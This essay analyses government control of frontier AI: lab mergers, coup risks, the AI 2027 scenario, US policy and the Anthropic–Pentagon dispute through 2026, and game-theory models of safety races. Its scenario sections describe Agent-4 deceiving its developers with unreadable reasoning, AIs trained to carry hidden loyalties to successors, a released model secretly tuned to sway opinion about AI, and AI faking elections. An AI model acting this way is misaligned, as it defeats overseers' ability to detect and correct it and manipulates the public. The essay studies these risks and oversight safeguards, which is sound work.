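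A single site is also easier to cripple. Harris and Harris point out that an enemy could sabotage the secure datacentre, forcing the project to stop or move to a less secure one. And the government can improve security without a merger. In *AI 2027* it also imposes some of OpenBrain's rules on trailing companies, and Harris and Harris want better protection for existing laboratories even if no national project follows. The espionage argument therefore supports government help with security much more strongly than it supports a merger.

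A better argument for merging the American companies is that it would leave more time for safety work. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that the AI is safe. He thinks this might be possible with a two-year lead and impossible with a two-month lead. Competition between American companies makes even a long national lead hard to use this way. If China is twelve months behind the leading American company and another American company is three months behind, the leader can pause for only three months before someone overtakes it. If the American companies merged, they could pause for twelve.

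Merging rivals into the leading developer gives it more time to pause only if its closest competitor is American. In *AI 2027*, the trailing American companies release models in July 2027 that are close to what OpenBrain had in January, so they are roughly six months behind. In August, the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind, so merging the American companies then would not give OpenBrain more time to pause. The merger does give OpenBrain their chips, which help it regain the lead later.

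A merged project might not use its lead for safety, either. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain has its rivals' compute, and in April 2028 it has just built a superintelligence. Some of its alignment researchers beg for more time, because AIs wrote most of the tests used to judge the system safe. OpenBrain refuses, since DeepCent is close behind. The scenario is fiction, but this ending was meant to be hopeful.

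Common rules could also let competing companies slow down together. Aschenbrenner replies that regulators would take years to write safety standards, while an intelligence explosion would change the situation every week. This is a good objection to ordinary regulation, but a government strong enough to merge six companies in an emergency could presumably order all six to pause.

Separate companies can also catch one another's mistakes. In *AI 2027*, the competing chief executives are more sceptical of OpenBrain's safety record than its own leaders. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five and reduces groupthink, and then proves that Agent-4 is deceiving it. After a merger, such critics work for the merged project. They learn more about it, but they also have a stake in its success and no laboratory of their own to check its claims.

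China's reaction is another reason for caution. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide. They expect China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project, perhaps by quietly delaying shipments of transformers and generators. They think sabotage is more likely than open war but do not rule out a nuclear conflict. They defend the project by arguing that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke China too, and that China is already spying and building as fast as it can.

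Private development probably would not keep the peace, but a merger would still send a stronger signal. Chinese officials would have good reason to see it as proof of an all-out race, as Americans would if China did the same. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in compute makes Chinese leaders fear they can never catch up, and they consider war if they cannot get a mutual slowdown.

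A single project therefore makes most sense if the leading American companies are close to one another, China is well behind, and AI is improving too fast for ordinary regulation. With Chinese models only months behind in late 2026, it is far from clear that the second condition holds. Even if all three hold, a single project leaves a very small group in charge of the world's most powerful AI.

### Who commands the AI

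In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that the elected government should control superintelligence. He writes that a chief executive who had it might be able to overthrow the state, and that the structures AI companies set up to restrain their leaders "collapsed the first time they were tested". Courts, elections and a military tradition of refusing illegal orders have lasted much longer. He says the American armed forces could already seize power, but nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies their own nuclear weapons.

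But many of those restraints work because leaders need other people to carry out their orders. *AI 2027* explains that this may change once AI-controlled drones and robots are stronger than the human armed forces, because power would then depend more on whom the AI obeys than on what soldiers are willing to do. An American president could also have the kind of perfectly obedient robotic army that Aschenbrenner describes in *Situational Awareness*, where he warns that such an army and police force would end the risk of coups and popular revolts for dictators.

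Harris and Harris are more worried about American institutions. They think a political appointee who happened to oversee the project could hold more power than any leader in history, although nobody had appointed them with that in mind. They also find the comparison with nuclear weapons imperfect, because a launch crew can do little more than aim a missile and decide whether to fire it, while someone with a superintelligence can ask it for almost anything.

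A person could openly use a formal position to gain control of the AI. The Spec, OpenBrain's document on how its models should behave, is vague about whose orders they follow but seems to give company leaders the highest authority. A president could claim command of military AI as commander-in-chief. If the developers had trained the AI mainly to follow orders and only half-heartedly to obey the law, it might carry out any instruction that was not flagrantly illegal.

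Secret loyalty is harder to detect. A few executives and security staff could train the AI to serve them while it appeared to serve the company and the government. The AI would then train its successors to have the same loyalty, until copies worked throughout the economy and the armed forces. Formal authority can also lead to secret loyalty, because a chief executive whom the AI already obeys could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. *AI 2027* says this would probably not be illegal, so even an AI that strictly obeyed the law might comply.

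Whoever controlled the AI could then carry out a military coup or take power with much less violence. A president could replace officials with AIs that never object or leak, or keep a human in each post who does what the AI says. Superintelligent advice could help a politician win every negotiation and campaign, especially if opponents had no such advice or were given advice designed to mislead them. Elections might continue, with AI faking the results or shaping public opinion well enough to make faking them unnecessary. The new rulers could then replace even the allies who had helped them.

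These possibilities rest on arguments about future AI, and the scenarios don't test how likely they are. But people who build AI have worried about them for years. In an email included in court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned both men against a structure in which one person could become a dictator if they chose to.

Fear of someone else's coup can also motivate a coup. In *AI 2027*, a company leader might reason that the president will soon make the AI personally loyal to him, so the company has to act first. The president might reason that nobody elected the chief executive, so he should take control now and work out democratic safeguards later. Each could sincerely believe he was defending the country. The US and Chinese governments have the same problem with each other, but the company leader and the president work in the same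 organisation and have access to the same AI.

Nobody attempts a coup in the slowdown ending. Some leaders have scruples, and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Anyone plotting a coup would also have to deceive the alignment team while it was trying to save their lives. Safer-1 reasons in readable English, a choice made for safety that also protects against human conspirators, because the methods that reveal misaligned plans would also reveal a hidden loyalty. A plot would have been easier to hide with Agent-4, which reasoned in long lists of numbers that people could not read.

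### The committee as a government

After the merger, the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. It adopts rules to stop any member from taking over. The full committee must approve changes to the Spec, and its formal orders outrank those of individual leaders. The AIs must not help anyone change the goals of future AIs without approval. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the records of every conversation with the most powerful models, so nobody can plot in private with a superintelligence.

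These rules protect the members from one another much better than they protect everyone else. If the members agree, they can change the Spec and with it the AI's loyalties. If approval has to be unanimous, any one member can block a coup, but can also block the committee from handing its power to Congress. The members also rely on AI assistants to read the records, and if those assistants shared a hidden loyalty, they couldn't be trusted to report it.

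In the 2028 election, much depends on the committee members' goodwill. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and some members want to let the sitting government use it. The committee decides to give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might expose an unfair arrangement. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress is too slow, describes the committee vaguely as a group of experts, and wins. In May, OpenBrain had released a superhuman model to the public without disclosing that it had instructions to improve people's feelings about AI.

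*AI 2027* concludes that this arrangement cannot last. People would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back, and the committee would have to give it up or use the AI to end democracy. Members who wanted to share power could alert Congress or the press. A divided committee could not turn all the AIs against Congress, so legislators would keep some influence, and control might pass to them and later to the public. But some members might want to rule, and others might fear that investigators with superintelligent help would uncover their past crimes. The AI could also give them a way to seize power with very little risk. In the same ending, it organises a bloodless coup in China, and its owners could ask for something similar at home. *AI 2027* considers both outcomes plausible and suggests that the members would probably have decided among themselves in 2028,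 before outsiders understood what was at stake.

### Safeguards against a seizure of power

If developers can make an AI loyal to a person, they can probably make it loyal to the law. *AI 2027* suggests that they train military AI to refuse to help with coups and have testers try hard to make it help with one. In a real constitutional crisis, it could follow its best interpretation of the law or stay out and leave the matter to human forces. AIs that do research should refuse to secretly change their successors' goals. For AIs that give political advice, developers could publish the principles behind the advice, give competing groups access to the same abilities, and allow the most dangerous uses only while many people are watching.

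Harris and Harris add rules for the people in the project. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, and nobody could consult a highly persuasive AI alone. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, because government and laboratory staff told Harris and Harris that some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and would be legally protected when they did.

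These measures slow the project down by adding approvals, and every person who can check a decision is another person who might leak it to China. Harris and Harris accept that security will keep the group in control small, even though a small group is easier to corrupt. The clearance rules in *AI 2027* are an extreme case of this conflict between security and oversight. They push out possible whistleblowers in May 2027, yet a whistleblower alerts the public to Agent-4 in October, and fear of another whistleblower helps keep the 2028 election fair.

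When a government adopts these measures may matter as much as the measures themselves. Harris and Harris want the checks in place before the AI is powerful enough to misuse, since the people in charge could later refuse them. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee writes its rules only after the merger, when its members already control half the world's AI compute. Congress would have more bargaining power earlier, while the companies still needed its money or its permission to merge.

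## What the US government and AI companies have done since 2025

As of December 2026, the US government buys AI from several frontier developers, tests their newest models before release and is fighting one of them in court. It has not merged any of these companies or taken part in running them. But officials have used or threatened to use several of the powers they have in the scenarios.

### Policy and contracts in 2025

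In July 2025, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), with the words "Winning the Race" on its cover. On its first page, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said that the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

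Much of the plan is about removing rules and building datacentres, but a few of its recommendations are closer to the scenarios. Government testers would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies would get highly secure datacentres. The Pentagon would also sign agreements giving it priority use of companies' computing power in a national emergency. Unlike the emergency merger in *AI 2027*, these agreements would not give one developer its rivals' chips.

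In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Members of the administration compared it in scale to the Manhattan Project, according to McKenzie (2025), a science policy reporter. The programme aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy runs it and plans to connect supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, with help from companies, universities and the department's 17 national laboratories.

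Harris and Harris would have put a national superintelligence project in the same department. But Genesis mainly uses AI for research and leaves the frontier developers under their own management, so it is not the project Aschenbrenner predicted, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. It could make such a project easier to start, because the department would already have a computing platform and working relationships with the companies.

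The Pentagon began buying directly from frontier developers in mid-2025. It announced an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June, and agreements with the same ceiling with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in July. OpenAI's was an "other transaction" agreement, the type of contract *AI 2027* had guessed OpenBrain would have. The four agreements together were worth at most $800 million, about a tenth of one per cent of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on datacentres this year, so the money alone gave the Pentagon little power over any of the developers.

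### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute began over two restrictions in Anthropic's contract terms. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. This would prevent suppliers from imposing any limits on military use beyond those set by law.

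On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote in a public statement that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its restrictions. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one would treat Claude as a danger and the other would treat it as essential. A day later, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks and said the agreement contained similar limits.

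The government then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do business with the company, even on unrelated work. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

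The government had issued two parallel designations, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, which reached opposite conclusions. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 27 August (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her order permanently blocks the measures she reviewed, including the ban across federal agencies and the order to contractors, but the Pentagon can still stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

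The narrower case, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerned a 2018 procurement security law. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government, holding that the department "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its information systems, by its staff or by contractors, was a security risk that the law covers. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, but under the California order it cannot extend the exclusion to the rest of the government or to its contractors' other business.

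On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that show no sign of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for such a prediction. The September ruling stands unless the court rehears the case and changes the result.

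The Pentagon and Anthropic both have serious arguments. Aschenbrenner would probably agree with the Pentagon that elected governments should decide how to use military technology. A general who depends on a model also has reason to worry if the supplier has its own views on how to use it. Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon knew the terms and could have bought from someone else. Judge Lin similarly reasoned that a customer may reject a supplier's conditions but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for having them. That distinction protects Anthropic's other business, but another developer can still supply AI for the uses Anthropic objected to.

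The case also shows how slowly courts work compared with the pace of AI development in the scenarios. Nine months after the designation, judges still disagree about whether it was legal. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to Agent-4 in eight months.

### From voluntary tests to control over releases

The federal government began testing frontier models under President Biden, in an institute that the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has voluntary agreements with the main developers to test models before release for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm DWT (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all submitted models by June 2026.

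The White House became much more interested in the national security risks of AI after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that officials had spent months dismissing those risks before this shift. They drafted an order under which companies could share new models with the government 14 to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He worried that the order could "get in the way" of competing with China (techyes, 2026, *Trump ai executive order*).

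In the order he signed on 2 June, Trump asks for government access to frontier models up to 30 days before their wider release, but he does not create a licensing requirement. Security agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, and the government helps decide which companies may use them early, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Fear of China thus led the government to shorten its maximum review period from three months to one, but not to drop the review.

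In practice the government may have more control than the order gives it. In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could access the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. OpenAI had restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result "de facto" licensing and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether companies may still share them with foreign governments.

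Developers can find it hard to refuse the federal government even when a system is voluntary, because they want its contracts and its help with energy and construction, and they have seen how it treated Anthropic. But the rules are secret and the accounts of pressure are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company could safely refuse.

On 29 September, the heads of several companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The signatories included Musk, leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and Amodei, whose company had lost in the appeals court four days earlier. They promised stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed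 accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the accord as an instruction to press ahead.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). US government documents may now use "super intelligence" for a customer-service chatbot, so the term is no longer evidence that officials expect superintelligence in the scenarios' sense.

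Supervision has since moved closer to the president. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the testing centre, officially an independent part of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. This may help warnings reach the president sooner, but it could also make it harder for testers to give him results he does not want.

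*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the task force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. About nine weeks earlier, the companies had promised to work with auditors in an accord that everyone described as voluntary.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has proposed many AI bills but passed very few. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). By December there were three more detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous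 models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable for unintended harm and allows limits on how fast AI abilities grow |

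The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It grew out of a draft of almost 300 pages that many people criticised because it would have overridden state laws. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a shorter version in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The newsletter Policy Gradients explains that this version would still have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte, the leading Republican sponsor, has not formally joined it.

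Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, and it would let the testing centre require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating it. Covering internal models matters because the most dangerous model in *AI 2027*, Agent-4, is never released to the public. A rule that applies only to models about to be released, like the one in the June order, would not have covered it.

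The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028, by which time the AI Futures Project expects companies to have superhuman AI researchers. Passage in January is very unlikely, because unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins that month and the sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Democrats will then be in the majority, which improves the chances in Congress, though Trump could still veto a bill.

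### Proposals to slow down

Some of the pressure for government control comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and described how it might work in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts evaluators inside the laboratories and lets the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

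The cost of such a wait depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If the company keeps using its old model in the meantime, and only algorithmic progress counts:

delay in calendar days = length of wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

If a company's progress multiplier is 1.7 and the next model would raise it to 2, waiting 90 days sets the company back by about 14 days. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier doubles from 25 to 50 in a month, and the same wait would then set it back by 45 days. A single wait can never set a company back by more than the length of the wait, so a rival more than 90 days behind would not overtake it. But the delays add up over several generations, and the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. The plan sets a company back further as AI research accelerates, which is also when time to test a model is most valuable.

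According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Large developers can indeed afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small developers can. A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress had leaked in October, which also gave critics some evidence. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent.

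The accusation fits that draft better than the November plan. A compulsory wait would mostly burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a government with the power to block training could use it against Anthropic too. Sacks's objection is more persuasive on the details, because a company that helps write the rules can shape the definition of a "much stronger" model to suit itself.

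### How the record compares with *AI 2027*

| Step in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading developer | Late 2026 | Contracts with four developers in mid-2025 |
| Officials learn that a model could be decisive in cyberwarfare | February 2027 | Mythos changed the administration's policy after April 2026 |
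| Military and intelligence staff join the developer's security team | February 2027 | No public sign |
| Everyone working on the models needs a security clearance | May 2027 | No public sign |
| Officials share in managing the company | October 2027 | Company boards keep control, with outside auditors |
| The president uses the Defense Production Act to pool compute | November 2027 | A threat to use the Act against Anthropic, for a different purpose |

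Of the steps that have happened, the contracts came more than a year early and the alarm about hacking about ten months early. The remaining steps are all dated 2027, so none is late yet. Security is the most likely to be late. The government has spent 2026 arguing about who may use the models, and there is little public evidence that it has made them harder to steal. It could have helped the developers secretly, but clearances for thousands of employees would be hard to hide.

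*AI 2027* did not anticipate a public fight between the government and a leading developer. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading developer, accepts each new condition in its government contract, while Anthropic refused one and sued. Only the trailing companies ask for regulation in the scenario, but the head of a leading company is now asking for it, and an adviser to the president opposes it.

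Some of these differences arise because several American companies have similarly capable frontier models. The Pentagon could exclude Claude because it could use models from OpenAI, Google or xAI instead. Competition also weakened Anthropic's position, since a developer that refuses a military use can expect a rival to take the contract. Companies could resist more effectively if they all insisted on the same limits, but the government can offer each of them a reason to drop those limits.

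Having several suppliers also gives the government less reason to take one over, because it can threaten to buy elsewhere, which is cheaper and legally safer than seizing control of a company. With several suppliers, officials also have to supervise many developers at once, and industry-wide rules, such as a common testing framework, suit that task better than amendments to one company's contract.

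This could change quickly if one company's research accelerated enough to put it far ahead of the others. Its model would be much harder to replace, so the company could more easily refuse the government's terms, but the government would also have a much stronger reason to compel it. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against a company even though it could replace that company's model.

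## Game-theory models of why rivals cut safety

In the takeoff scenarios, people who know that an AI may be dangerous deploy it anyway because they fear a rival. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this is rational. Formal models of AI races leave out most of politics, but they show how much the decision depends on a few beliefs, such as how close the rival is and how bad losing control of the AI would be.

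### The basic race model

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

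A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. If the winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, the winner's expected payoff is *s* and each loser's is (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Cutting safety to win is not worthwhile for the rival if:

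*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

If the leader starts with more safety than this, the rival undercuts it, the leader cuts its own safety to get back in front, and the process continues until the rival would rather lose. Safety cannot exceed 1, so:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ / *e*

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The rival could still win by cutting its own safety to 0.1, but then it would have only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth as much to the rival, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own and the leader has a 20% chance of succeeding. With a gap of 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety.

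| Gap in capability | Leader's safety if enmity is 0.25 | If enmity is 0.5 | If enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The simplest safety argument for export controls is that a larger lead allows more caution. But under the formula, controls would not improve safety if they doubled both the gap between the rivals and their enmity.

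A government could also try to reduce enmity by making defeat less bad for the loser. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the gap is 0.1, enmity is 0.5, and the winner must donate 80% of the prize. The donations go to causes that every developer values at three-quarters as much as having the money itself. The effective enmity falls to 0.125, and the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.64, even though it gives most of the prize away, because it is much more likely to have a prize.

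Enforcement is difficult because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A promise between states would be even harder to enforce, because no court could make a country share its superintelligence.

### Information and the number of teams

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. The model spreads the teams' capabilities evenly between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that capability mostly decides the race, while a low *μ* means that a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

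| What the teams know | Enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | Enmity 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then chooses its precautions for an average race, whereas a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead of a rival just behind it. But when enmity and *μ* are both low, publishing everyone's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own.

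More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are then more likely to be close in capability. With enmity and *μ* both at 1 and all capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. The exception is a race in which capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and they are less likely to win when they have many rivals.

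Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, so it would be a mistake to conclude that governments should simply keep their AI progress secret. The teams in their model also have accurate expectations about how capable the others might be, which real governments may not have. If the true gap is 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, a leader that wrongly thinks the gap is 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.2 when it could have chosen 1.

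### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In the basic model somebody always builds the AI, so two countries cannot jointly decide to go slowly. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model that decision in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Each of two countries chooses either a careful pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of coming first falls from 50% to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

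Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 25%. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first by 25 percentage points, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so accelerating gains it 2. If the shared cost is only 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

| Shared cost 1 | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
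| **US accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China each do better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get a payoff of 5, although each would get 6 if both were careful. Trust does not help, because each would accelerate even if it were certain the other would be careful.

If the shared cost is 4, the payoffs change:

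| Shared cost 4 | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **US accelerates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now neither country wants to accelerate if the other is careful, because accelerating would get it 4 instead of 6. But if the other accelerates, a country gets 2 by accelerating too and 0 by being careful. This is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a coordination game. Mutual caution and a mutual race are both stable, and each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

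The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the shared cost exceeds the gain from accelerating alone:

*c* > (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

In the example, this happens at a cost of 2. The same payoffs determine how much a country must trust its rival for caution to be the better choice. The probability that the rival will also be careful must be higher than the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost. With a gain of 2 and a cost of 4, the probability must be above 50%. With a cost of 20, it only has to be above 10%.

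### Which beliefs change the game

Fear of losing control can lead to the trust dilemma, and so can doubt that coming first is worth so much, which makes *A* − *B* smaller. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that losing the race is much less frightening if AGI does not give its owner a decisive advantage. They write that the case for racing also requires that AGI is feasible soon and that some other country is racing or will race.

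Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that countries face a trust dilemma even if they believe superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage. An AI that could defeat every army would be extremely dangerous to its own developers if they lost control of it. It would also have to improve so fast to outpace every rival that they would have little time to develop ways of controlling it. The paper adds the risks of war and of a small group taking over the winning country. In its illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both refrain from building superintelligence and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that refrains alone gets 0.

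These numbers depend on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments mainly seek to survive, so winning alone adds little to their security. A government that wanted dominance could value a controlled superintelligence of its own at 20, mutual restraint at 10 and losing control at 0. It would then prefer to race alone unless it thought the chance of losing control was above 50%. With the other payoffs unchanged, a government that valued winning at 11 would prefer restraint if that chance were above about 9%. Two governments can therefore agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about whether to race.

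A government's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it could build now. It also thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. If it thought the chance of China building one was 5%, it would refrain. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, has sliders for readers to enter their own probability of doom and other estimates, which is fair because the dispute is mostly about those inputs.

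It is easy to get a prisoner's dilemma by leaving disaster out of the payoffs. In a long paper on the economics of automation, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, *ψ*:

security = own capability − *ψ* × rival's capability

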